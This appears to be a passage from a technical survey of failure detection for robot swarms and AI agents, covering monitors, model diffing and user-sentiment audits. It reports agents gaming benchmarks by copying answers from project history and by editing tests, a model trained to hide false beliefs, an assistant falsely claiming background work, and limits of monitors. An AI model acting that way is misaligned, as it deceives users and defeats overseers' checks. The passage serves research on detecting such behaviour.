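The monitor detects failures fairly well when they change what the agent does, but badly when the agent acts as usual on bad information. The same pattern appeared in 604 runs from ATBench, a test collection built by another team, where the monitor detected 51% of cases in which an agent used excessive privileges and 4% of cases of inaccurate information.

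To improve detection of bad information, Dubey added nine metrics on the content of tool results, such as how much a result differs from the query and whether its format is valid. The best way of using them raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% of 313 cases, and detection of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. Removing the uncertainty channel made no measurable difference in the four datasets where Dubey tried it. Dubey chose the useful additions after seeing what the monitor missed.

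Detection also depends on how long a run continues after a failure starts. Dubey compared the echo-state network with the Mahalanobis distance, a simpler score with no memory of earlier steps. This distance is the square root of T² with every direction kept, and it is 9.5 in the two-metric example of the slipping robot. The network's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run lasted at most three steps after the failure began, and 40 points higher when it lasted at least nine. Many real runs end too soon for the network to gain the larger advantage. In AFTraj-2K, another outside collection, 61% of failing runs ended within three steps of the failure, and a threshold set to flag 5% of healthy runs caught only 4.8% of the failures.

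### A baseline for one model fails on another

The monitor's hardest test was a change of model. Dubey calibrated it on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and used it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with the same task, tools and plan for injecting failures. The measure was AUROC. If each failing run is paired with each healthy one, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the failing run scores higher. Random scoring would give about 0.5.

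The monitor scored 0.527 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it scored 0.885. The failures were detectable, but the monitor had originally learned a different model's normal behaviour, so it treated Llama's as abnormal. A team that changes its model, tools or settings has to collect new healthy runs before it can trust the alarms.

The monitors did even worse on natural failures. In 30 runs without injected failures, the agent's output was set to be more random than usual, and 11 runs failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, made up a count in three, and mixed up retrieved information in one. With their existing calibration, the monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC across all 11 failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so healthy runs usually scored higher than failing ones.

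Eleven failures are too few to establish that the monitors do worse than chance. The change in randomness also makes the result harder to interpret, because this kind of change upsets a baseline. But a baseline from runs with the same randomness still produced false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Dubey then planned a larger study of made-up facts, with a minimum of ten cases fixed in advance, but found only two in 55 runs. There is still no good evidence that this monitor detects natural failures, even though it detects some injected ones.

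### What simple checks caught instead

A few lines of code that tested whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven unfinished runs, with no false alarms. Dubey also wrote a check that recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another that confirms the agent made every tool call the task requires. On one set of runs, the total check caught 60% of failures, and the two together caught 96%. Neither flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. The learned monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 11 of the healthy runs.

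Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those same runs, so the comparison favoured the checks. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the figures were 54% and 93%, again with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. The checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama without any adjustment. They have no baseline to recalibrate because arithmetic is the same for every model.

The checks are precise enough to act on. Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then told the agent which check had failed. Of these runs, 45% then succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

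One-class learning is still useful despite these results, because the checks depend on knowing what a correct run looks like. Someone had to know that the answer should contain a total and which tool calls the task requires. If the total could not be recomputed, the checks would miss an error in it. Where part of the task is this well specified, it makes sense to write the check first and use a learned monitor for the rest. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step, so it can be left on. A language model that Dubey used to judge runs caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs, but it needs a model call for every check.

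### Reading a model's internal activations

All the signals so far come from outside the model. Someone with access to the model itself can also record its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. These might reveal a problem that never shows in the output. Dubey accepts that activations work better than telemetry when they are available, but companies that use a model through another company's service usually cannot record them.

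Naagarajan and Streif tested the idea in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. Just before each action, they recorded the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over the steps of successful runs, then scored each new step by

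z = √( (1/d) Σ ((hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² )

where hⱼ is the j-th activation and d is 4,096. A run's score is that of its most unusual step.

This formula treats each activation separately, so it ignores correlations between them. For the slipping robot with two metrics, it would give 1.5 and miss the fault that PCA finds easily. Including correlations would require far more healthy runs, because 4,096 activations form more than eight million pairs, and a few dozen successful runs contain too little data to estimate all their correlations reliably.

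In 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for a score based on the agent's text. But the number of steps in a run alone reached 0.716, which means much of the information in the activations was available without access to the model's internals. An internal signal would be most valuable for failures in which no tool returned an error, but for these the activation score fell to 0.624, with a margin of error that nearly reached chance.

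When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Naagarajan and Streif consider a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors, catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of healthy runs. They calculate that among 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it would flag about 32 failures and 95 healthy runs, so only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. With ten failures, the share would be 6%. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first. They also found that the baseline did not transfer cleanly to another domain or still work after the agent changed. Dubey found much the same with telemetry.

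Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply one-class learning to activations to detect unsafe requests. They convert the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One of their methods groups safe examples by these features and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest group. Across six models, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. Labelled examples therefore help when they are available, but Chen and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on them may do poorly on kinds of harm missing from its training data.

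### Failures that match the baseline

A one-class monitor cannot detect a failure that looks healthy on every recorded channel. If a worn motor slows the robot's wheels, the robot's ground speed falls too, and the readings look like those of a healthy robot driving slowly. With all three speeds at −1, Q is 0 and T² is 1.03, almost exactly the healthy average.

For agents, Dubey gives the example of a tool that returns a wrong but plausible number. The telemetry looks the same as it would for a correct number, so detecting the error requires an outside source. Slow changes of goal are almost as difficult to detect. When an agent moves away from its task a little at a time, each step follows predictably from the one before, and every monitor of step-by-step surprise that Dubey tested missed the change. Only a measure of the run's consistency with itself responded, and it responded weakly.

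Even a small share of failures in the baseline data weakens a monitor. In the two-metric example, slipping put the robot 9.5 standard deviations from normal. If 5% of the baseline readings came from robots slipping this way, the same reading would be only 3.9 standard deviations from normal. At 20% it would be 1.9, and a monitor with a typical limit of three standard deviations would miss it.

Some detectors are less sensitive than others to failing runs in the baseline. Naagarajan and Streif added failing runs to their baseline until these made up 30% of it. The activation score's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while the text score's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They suggest that most steps in a failing run are normal, so adding them barely moves the average activation. The text score represents each run as a whole, so a failing run adds its distinctive ending to the baseline.

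Most of the baseline runs in that experiment still succeeded. When a fault affects every run, as in the audit system, the monitor might well learn the fault as normal and raise its first alarm when somebody fixes it.

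## Comparing members of a population with one another

A stored baseline goes out of date when the system changes, and the fault may already have been present when the baseline was recorded. When many similar robots or models are running, engineers can instead compare each one with the others. If one warehouse robot delivers half as many boxes this morning as each of the other nine, it probably has a problem, regardless of how many boxes the fleet delivered last month.

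### Robots that judge their neighbours

Robots can detect that a neighbour has stopped, even when its battery is dead and it cannot report the fault itself. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) built a detector on this principle in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*. They tested it on 20 simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that could sense the distance and direction of others up to a metre away. Carminati and colleagues later used this detector as their point of comparison.

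Each robot describes every neighbour it can sense by six yes-or-no features:

- It has had another robot within 15 centimetres for most of the last ten seconds.
- It has had another robot between 15 and 30 centimetres away for most of the last ten seconds.
- It has covered more than 15% of the distance it could have covered in ten seconds at top speed.
- It turns while moving more than 5% of the time.
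- It turns with other robots nearby more than 5% of the time.
- It turns with no robots nearby more than 5% of the time.

Each robot gets only brief and noisy views of its neighbours, so the robots exchange descriptions and decide each feature's value by majority vote. Six binary features allow 2⁶ = 64 possible descriptions.

Each robot then decides which descriptions are normal by running a *cross-regulation model*, a simulation based on a theory of how the immune system learns to tolerate the body's own cells. Every neighbour adds simulated cells that display its description, and two kinds of immune cell compete to bind to them. Effector cells, which can start an attack, multiply when they bind to a displaying cell that has no regulatory cell on it. Regulatory cells, which suppress attacks, multiply only when an effector cell binds to the same displaying cell. If few cells display a description,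 the effector cells always win. If many do, either kind can win, and the researchers chose starting numbers that let the regulatory cells win. The robot therefore treats common descriptions as normal and rare ones as abnormal.

Immune cells that match one description also bind weakly to similar ones, with a strength of

θ = exp(−d / c)

where d is the number of features in which the two descriptions differ and c sets how quickly the strength falls. The cell populations carry over from one moment to the next, so the robot's idea of normal follows changes in what the swarm does.

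A robot collects these judgments for nine seconds and takes the majority. The swarm then votes for one second, and a verdict needs more than five votes. Tarapore and colleagues found that a longer collection period always reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

In each test, one robot had one of seven faults, and the researchers measured how much of a ten-minute run the swarm spent correctly identifying it. When the robots gathered, spread out, moved in formation or headed for a beacon, the swarm identified the three wheel faults and the two faults that made proximity sensors report nonexistent obstacles 89% of the time on average. The average was only 55% for proximity sensors that never reported an obstacle. A robot with this fault looked ordinary because its neighbours moved out of its way before it could bump into them. The average was 32% for errors in the sensor that locates other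 robots, and fell to 1% when the robots searched for resources and carried them home, because they hardly used that sensor.

With no faults in the swarm, the robots were classified as normal 97% to 99% of the time. A false alarm rate of 1% to 3% is low for one robot, but false alarms add up across a swarm. Suppose a swarm has 19 healthy robots, each wrongly flagged 2% of the time, and one faulty robot, correctly flagged 89% of the time. On average, the swarm would flag 0.38 healthy robots and 0.89 faulty ones at any moment, so about three in ten flagged robots would be healthy.

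Some false alarms came from robots that started far from the rest and wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they found the flock, which the others had formed within 30 seconds. The detector flagged the late robots because their behaviour was rare, which is its only criterion for a fault.

Using the current population as the baseline has a large advantage when the task changes. In runs where all 20 robots switched from one behaviour to another and back, false alarms averaged 1% or less, whether the robots switched together or one at a time. A baseline recorded while the robots were gathering would probably have flagged the whole swarm as soon as it spread out.

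The method also works outside simulation. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) tested it on seven real robots with three tasks and several sensor and actuator faults. They report that the robots detected one another's faults reliably, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation. The population was small, though, so each robot had at most six others for comparison.

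In all this work, people chose the six features and most of the thresholds. The robots learned only which combinations of feature values were abnormal. A warehouse robot with a jammed lifter would move and turn much like the others, so its six features would probably have the same values as a healthy robot's.

### Comparing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that writes software can run almost any command, so a short list of yes-or-no features would leave out most of what it does. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built for reviewing agents' actions, instead derives its description of behaviour from records of those actions. It needs at least two groups of runs, such as different models on the same test or one model on different tests.

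A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out file names and other project details. For example, if an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file, the model writes that the agent read a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. Without this step, actions would group by project instead of by purpose.

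Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then places the actions on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions tend to be close together. For each group, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δᵢ(p) = fᵢ(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ fⱼ(p)

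Here fᵢ(p) is the density of group i at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over the other K − 1 groups. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. The first model's difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so its map shows that area in red. If all three models read files equally often, the difference for reading files is 0, even if they do it often.

A reviewer can explore the map or follow a suggested order. The first suggestion is the action with the largest density difference. After that, each remaining action gets a score:

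score = w × d

The weight w rises with the density difference, from 0.1 where there is no difference to 1 at the maximum, and falls below 0.1 where the group is under-represented. The distance d is the distance on the map to the nearest action already suggested. If a reviewer has just read an action from the most distinctive cluster, a neighbouring action with a weight of 1 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.1. An action from another cluster, with a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 2, scores 0.8 and comes next, so the reviewer does not keep reading about the same behaviour.

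### A flaw in a coding benchmark

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, showed a distinctive cluster of commands that read the project's history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it.

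The researchers told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and reran the models. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each. A two-task loss could be due to chance for any single model, but MiniMax-M2.5's larger loss and longer running time are strong evidence that copying had inflated its score.

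This discovery is the best evidence for the method because nobody had reported the flaw before. The other two cases were rediscoveries. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, a model called iQuest-Coder had also read future fixes from a project's history. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, the researchers compared GPT-5's actions with those it took on the original, solvable tasks. They found separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests.

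### How much the comparison contributes

Zhong and colleagues measured how quickly a reader following the suggested order reaches misbehaviour. They wrote strict rules to identify clear cases in each test, then recorded the position of the first such case in the list, averaged over ten trials. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
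|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method reached a clear case 6 to 23 times sooner than random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where removing the comparison moved the first clear case from position 4 to position 62, with wide variation between trials. On the other two tests, looking at the densest parts of the suspect group's own map worked almost as well. Misbehaviour in those tests was common enough to form a dense cluster by itself. The evidence that comparing groups helps therefore comes mainly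 from ImpossibleBench, where misbehaviour was rarest.

The clustering method, HDBSCAN, also compared groups, but it ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. It did worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though the researchers chose its settings using the known answers. Many unusual actions occur only once, and this ranking mixes them with behaviour that one group repeats. Hodoscope does better by favouring places where one group has many actions and the others have few.

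The search could be harder in practice for two reasons. First, the researchers looked only at lists for groups that they knew contained misbehaviour. Without that knowledge, someone checking Commit0 would have 15 lists to read, although reading the top action on each would still take little time. Second, the reviewer must recognise the misbehaviour. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent read the project history to get the answer, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they had described the known exploit. A person could make the same mistake when looking at a single command, but would at least have reason to ask why a whole cluster was peculiar to one model.

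Hodoscope's running cost is small. Processing 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost about $35, and the weaker models in the table would make it cheaper.

### Giving the discoveries to an automated judge

Once reviewers have found a kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it to an *LLM judge*, a language model used to check records for problems. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. They started with basic instructions to look for cheating and never accept changes to the tests, then added six examples from the clusters that Hodoscope had shown them.

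| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Detection rate without examples | Detection rate with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The detection rates are for a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs. The examples helped GPT-4.1 but harmed the strongest judge, which went from missing 14% of the cheating to 42%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong judge already detects these patterns, and that examples may make it focus on them at the expense of its own reasoning. They did not vary the examples or their number, so a better selection might avoid the harm. Still, a team with a strong judge would be wise to leave the judge's instructions unchanged and check for the new pattern separately.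 For Commit0, a search for commands that read the project history would be enough.

### Comparing whole models

A new model often replaces an older one, which makes the older one an obvious baseline. *Model diffing* searches for differences between two models, either in what they write or in how they work internally, without a list of behaviours to test. One approach asks a language model to read outputs from both and propose differences in plain words. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) describes an early version that works on any two collections of text. GPT-3 read samples from both collections and proposed 60 hypotheses about how they differed. Many were no more often true of text in the first collection than of text in the second, so the method used another language model to check each hypothesis and discard the failures.

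Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, put the same 1,000 real user prompts to two models. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and a program grouped similar differences into hypotheses such as "model A gives more harmful advice". The researchers then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with an LLM judge and calculated two numbers:

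frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the predicted model shows it more / prompts where the behaviour appears

Combining a hypothesis's accuracy and frequency into one score can hide important findings. In one experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared a small model with a version that had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and was right every time (an accuracy of 100%). If the score is the number of right cases minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of prompts, this hypothesis gets 3.4%. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, would get the same score.

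The researchers compared this approach with one that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations into many *features*, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in text. A third model reads both models' replies, and the method looks for features that respond more often to one model's replies than to the other's. The two approaches were about equally accurate, but the sparse autoencoder identified details of the text rather than behaviour. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the first approach found the increase in tables, while the sparse autoencoder found an increase in vertical bars and hyphens.

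Testing on new prompts removes many false findings, but the remaining findings still need careful interpretation. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a hypothesis counts as valid if a separate language model can use it to tell which of two models wrote a reply. The method also controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. A valid hypothesis is still not an explanation. It may combine several differences in tone, style and content, of which only some may be real, and it applies only to the kinds of prompts the researchers used.

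In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues used a model trained to assume its user was female, which some of them had helped create for an earlier study. The choice of prompts caused both approaches to miss this assumption, though both reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. The researchers later found that only a few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, and that it rarely appeared even in replies to those.

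### Differences inside the models

A difference that never appears in the replies may still show up in the models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared activations using a *crosscoder*, a network that learns one list of features for two models. It is trained to reconstruct both models' activations for the same text, with only a few features active at a time. An ordinary crosscoder favours features that help with both models, which is a drawback for finding differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone and left the rest to be shared.

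Among the features reserved for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, the researchers found one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, had one for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these, but they were surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for copyrighted text, although it usually made up the text instead of reciting it.

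The crosscoder had 131,072 features, and the researchers reserved 5% of them, or more than 6,500. They acknowledge that most of these did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. To narrow the list, they picked out features whose automatically written descriptions sounded concerning, then tested whether changing those features changed the model's behaviour. This selection depends on someone's idea of what is concerning, even though the crosscoder itself does not. It might therefore exclude a feature for something harmful if its description sounded dull.

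On artificial data where the true differences were known, reserving features found more of them but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, because tests can remove false findings but cannot recover missed ones. Chance also affects what a crosscoder finds. Across five training runs with different settings or random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan two or three times. One run is therefore not enough to conclude that a difference is absent.

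In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain another source of false findings. Further training can change how a model represents an idea without adding a new one. Current methods of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases, so an old idea in a new form may look like something only the new model has. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test further.

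Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o before its release. The previous version would have been the right baseline. But they also say that their method can struggle when one model is a further-trained version of the other, and an update is usually a further-trained version of the previous model.

### Differences in the scores for each word

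For a model and its further-trained version, a simpler method may work better. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a raw score called a *logit*. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the old model's logit from the new one's:

Δ(v) = ℓ₂(v) − ℓ₁(v)

where ℓ₁(v) and ℓ₂(v) are the two models' logits for token v. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, and note the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position. They then rank tokens by how often they appear among these 100. If a model has learned a lot about baking, "cake" may rise slightly even in texts about something else, although the model would never actually write it there.

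Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI rating systems prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes get higher ratings if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The top-ranked tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief. Together, the top-ranked tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

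The researchers matched the tokens to the beliefs with the full list in front of them, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The match for "Kotlin" is unlikely to be a coincidence, but "math" and "Tech" also counted as matches, and words that common might match something on any long list. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model believed about it, but could at least use the tokens to decide where to start asking questions.

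The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts produced words for colours, which pointed to a belief about replies in Spanish that ordinary web text had not revealed. The method also needs both models' logits, and the models must tokenize text the same way.

### Failures that everyone shares

Hodoscope's formula shows how group comparison weakens as a failure becomes more widespread. Suppose that m of the K groups share a failure, with the same density f at some point on the map, and the other groups have none. The density difference for each affected group is then

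Δ = f − (m − 1) f / (K − 1) = f (K − m) / (K − 1)

With 15 models, the difference is f if one model is affected, 0.71f if five are, 0.5f if eight are, and 0 if all 15 are. MiniMax-M2.5 still stood out on Commit0, although five models had inflated scores. If all 15 had copied from the project history equally often, the cluster would have been uncoloured on every model's map.

A fault shared by most of a robot swarm can make the healthy robots look abnormal. If 15 of 20 robots had the same broken wheel, for example, driving in circles would be common behaviour, and the five healthy robots would probably be flagged. A dishonest majority could cause the same error. Carminati and colleagues' classifiers are less vulnerable because they were trained on labelled faults.

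When a failure affects every member of a population, the usual remedy is to compare the members with their own behavior at other times or on other tasks. If a software update jams every lifter in the warehouse, the robots still behave very differently from how they did the day before. If every model cheats on one benchmark, a comparison with other benchmarks may reveal it, as it did for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench. Comparing across tasks also turns up more harmless differences, because different tasks call for different actions.

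Comparing groups, however they are chosen, cannot reveal a defect that has affected every member from the start, as when the audit system treated every document as an invoice.

### Failures that happen once

Very rare failures cause the opposite problem. In the SWE-bench records, 79 of iQuest-Coder's 4,006 actions used the main command for reading project history, enough to form a visible cluster. A single action contributes only 1/4,006 of the group's density, so its weight in the suggested order would be barely above 0.1. A reviewer might still reach it, probably late in the list, if it lay far from everything else on the map.

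The summaries can also remove evidence of a failure. Because they leave out file names, an agent that deletes the wrong file may get the same summary as one that deletes the right file, and both actions then appear in the same place on the map. Users can still click on an action to read the original record, but nothing on the map would prompt them to check the wrong deletion.

Comparing whole models has the same weakness. If a new model does something dangerous in one reply out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of triggering it even once, and one case would not be enough to show a pattern.

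In a swarm, by contrast, a single faulty robot among 20 is easy to find if its fault persists, because its neighbours observe it repeatedly. A two-second fault would probably be outvoted, because the majority vote covers nine seconds of observations. One-class learning suits brief events better because it can flag a single reading that is far enough from normal. When a failure affects only one run and looks ordinary in the records, such as an agent deleting a user's file, that user may be the only person who notices.

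## Finding signals in users' reactions, transcripts and past incidents

If an agent wrongly deletes a user's file, the user will probably react, perhaps by complaining, asking how to get the file back or becoming curt. These reactions are signals too, and a team can search transcripts for them without knowing what went wrong.

### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

OpenAI has tried this on conversations with ChatGPT. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to find past conversations in which the user's sentiment gets worse. For each one, the model considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change and, if so, describes the problem with quotations as evidence. Models then cluster these diagnoses to show which problems recur. The conversations come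 only from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Nobody has to list possible failures first. The user's reaction shows the judge where to look, and the judge works out what went wrong from its general understanding of how an assistant should behave.

In one conversation that the method found, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and giving delivery times, although it could not work that way. The user waited for hours and asked it to go faster before it admitted this. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions, but didn't make clear whether to delete particular cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. Without the user's report, the macro would look like a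 reasonable answer to an ambiguous request.

Sometimes the method finds a problem by luck. One user asked for help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation for worsening sentiment because the messages described the user as distressed.

Sheahan found that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. This makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but most violations may still be in other conversations. For example, if sentiment worsened in 5% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain violations, they would account for only about 10% of conversations with violations.

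The quality of the judge matters a great deal. Sheahan tested several on a collection of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, in which problems were more common than in normal use. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to those of human experts, followed by those of OpenAI's older o3 and then o1. The judges ranked in the same order on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Letting a judge think for longer also improved its severity ratings, but using a more capable model improved them more. Sheahan suggests that o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this kind of audit.

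To check the clusters, Sheahan compared the problems found in different models. GPT-5's problems more often concerned its tone, and it made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. Both differences matched what users and OpenAI had already said publicly. This shows that the method picks up real differences between models, but not that it can find unknown ones. The individual cases are better evidence of discovery, though several are of familiar types, such as overconfident answers.

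### Failures without a reaction

A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to become upset. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often failures like this happen. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be released without identifying details.

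Language models labelled the conversations. A failure counted as *visible* if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by correcting the assistant, expressing frustration or repeating the request. It counted as *invisible* if the user did not notice or react to it. A conversation with failures of both types counted as *mixed*.

By these labels, 62,557 of the conversations contained a failure. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor relying on overt signs of failure would catch only 12% of failures. But mixed conversations also contain a reaction, so such a monitor could find up to 21% of the failing conversations, although it might miss part of what went wrong in the mixed ones.

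The 79% is hard to interpret because "invisible" covers both users who believe a false answer and users who see that an answer is useless and leave without saying so. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the "walkaway", the user stops without a resolution or a complaint. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had almost no chance to react within the transcript. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

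Their own totals imply that most of the invisible failures were in single-message conversations, although they write that this is not the case. About 13,200 failing conversations were visible or mixed. These made up half of the failures in longer conversations, so at most about 13,200 invisible failures were in longer conversations. That leaves at least 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three quarters, in conversations where the user sent one message.

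The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the ones used in the analysis, and it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94% of labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations. But both models based these labels on the same short report of features that three models had tagged earlier, such as a factual error or a frustrated user, and not on the conversations themselves. When they labelled the raw conversations instead, they agreed on 86%. Sharing a report makes agreement easier, but the report could still be wrong. The standard also seems strict, even allowing for the weaker models of the time, since 63% of all the conversations counted as failures.

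Potts and Sudhof repeated the analysis by giving 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Fewer than 10% of the new replies failed, which is an informative drop. Most of those failures were still invisible, but that share is uninformative because no user saw the new replies or could react to them.

The 50% figure is therefore the most useful one for a team that searches for reactions. About half of the failures seem to produce no overt reaction, even in conversations long enough to contain one. Sheahan's method should find some of these failures, because it looks for subtle changes in tone as well as complaints, and its judges sometimes identified problems that users did not seem to notice. It would still miss a failure that users enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

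Reactions also misrepresent which failures are most common. Among the ten most frequent subjects in WildChat, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Creative writing was associated with cases in which the assistant answered a different question from the one the user meant and nobody mentioned it. A team that ranked problems by the number of upset users would probably give too much attention to subjects in which users can check the answers.

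### Turning comments into metrics

A monitor needs metrics that it can apply to every run. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to derive them from complaints about individual runs. People look through an agent's run and write down what the agent did well or badly. For example, one person noted that a web-browsing agent had failed to choose an iPhone 14 or 15.

A language model splits each comment into separate remarks, marks them as positive or negative, and links each to the behaviour it refers to. For example, it linked one remark to the agent's choice of an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu. Another model groups remarks about similar behaviour and turns each group into a metric with a name, a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. The iPhone remark went into a metric called "element interaction accuracy", which covers how the agent uses the menus and buttons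 on a page. An LLM judge can then rate any run as good or bad on each metric, or mark the metric as not applicable.

People have to read runs and comment on them, but they don't have to specify a metric or a type of failure in advance. Reading and commenting took less than five minutes per run, and 80 runs with one comment each were enough to produce a set of metrics. In one dataset, the comments came from people who had used the agent, and in the others, they came from five of the researchers.

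Zhu and colleagues use two measures to decide how many metrics to keep:

coverage = remarks that match one of the judge's ratings / all remarks

redundancy = ratings that match no remark / all ratings

Suppose people make ten remarks about a set of runs and the judge produces 16 good or bad ratings. If eight of those ratings each match a different remark, coverage is 80% and redundancy is 50%. The method generates 20 sets of four to 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the highest coverage, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It then repeats the search with similar numbers of metrics until the results stabilize.

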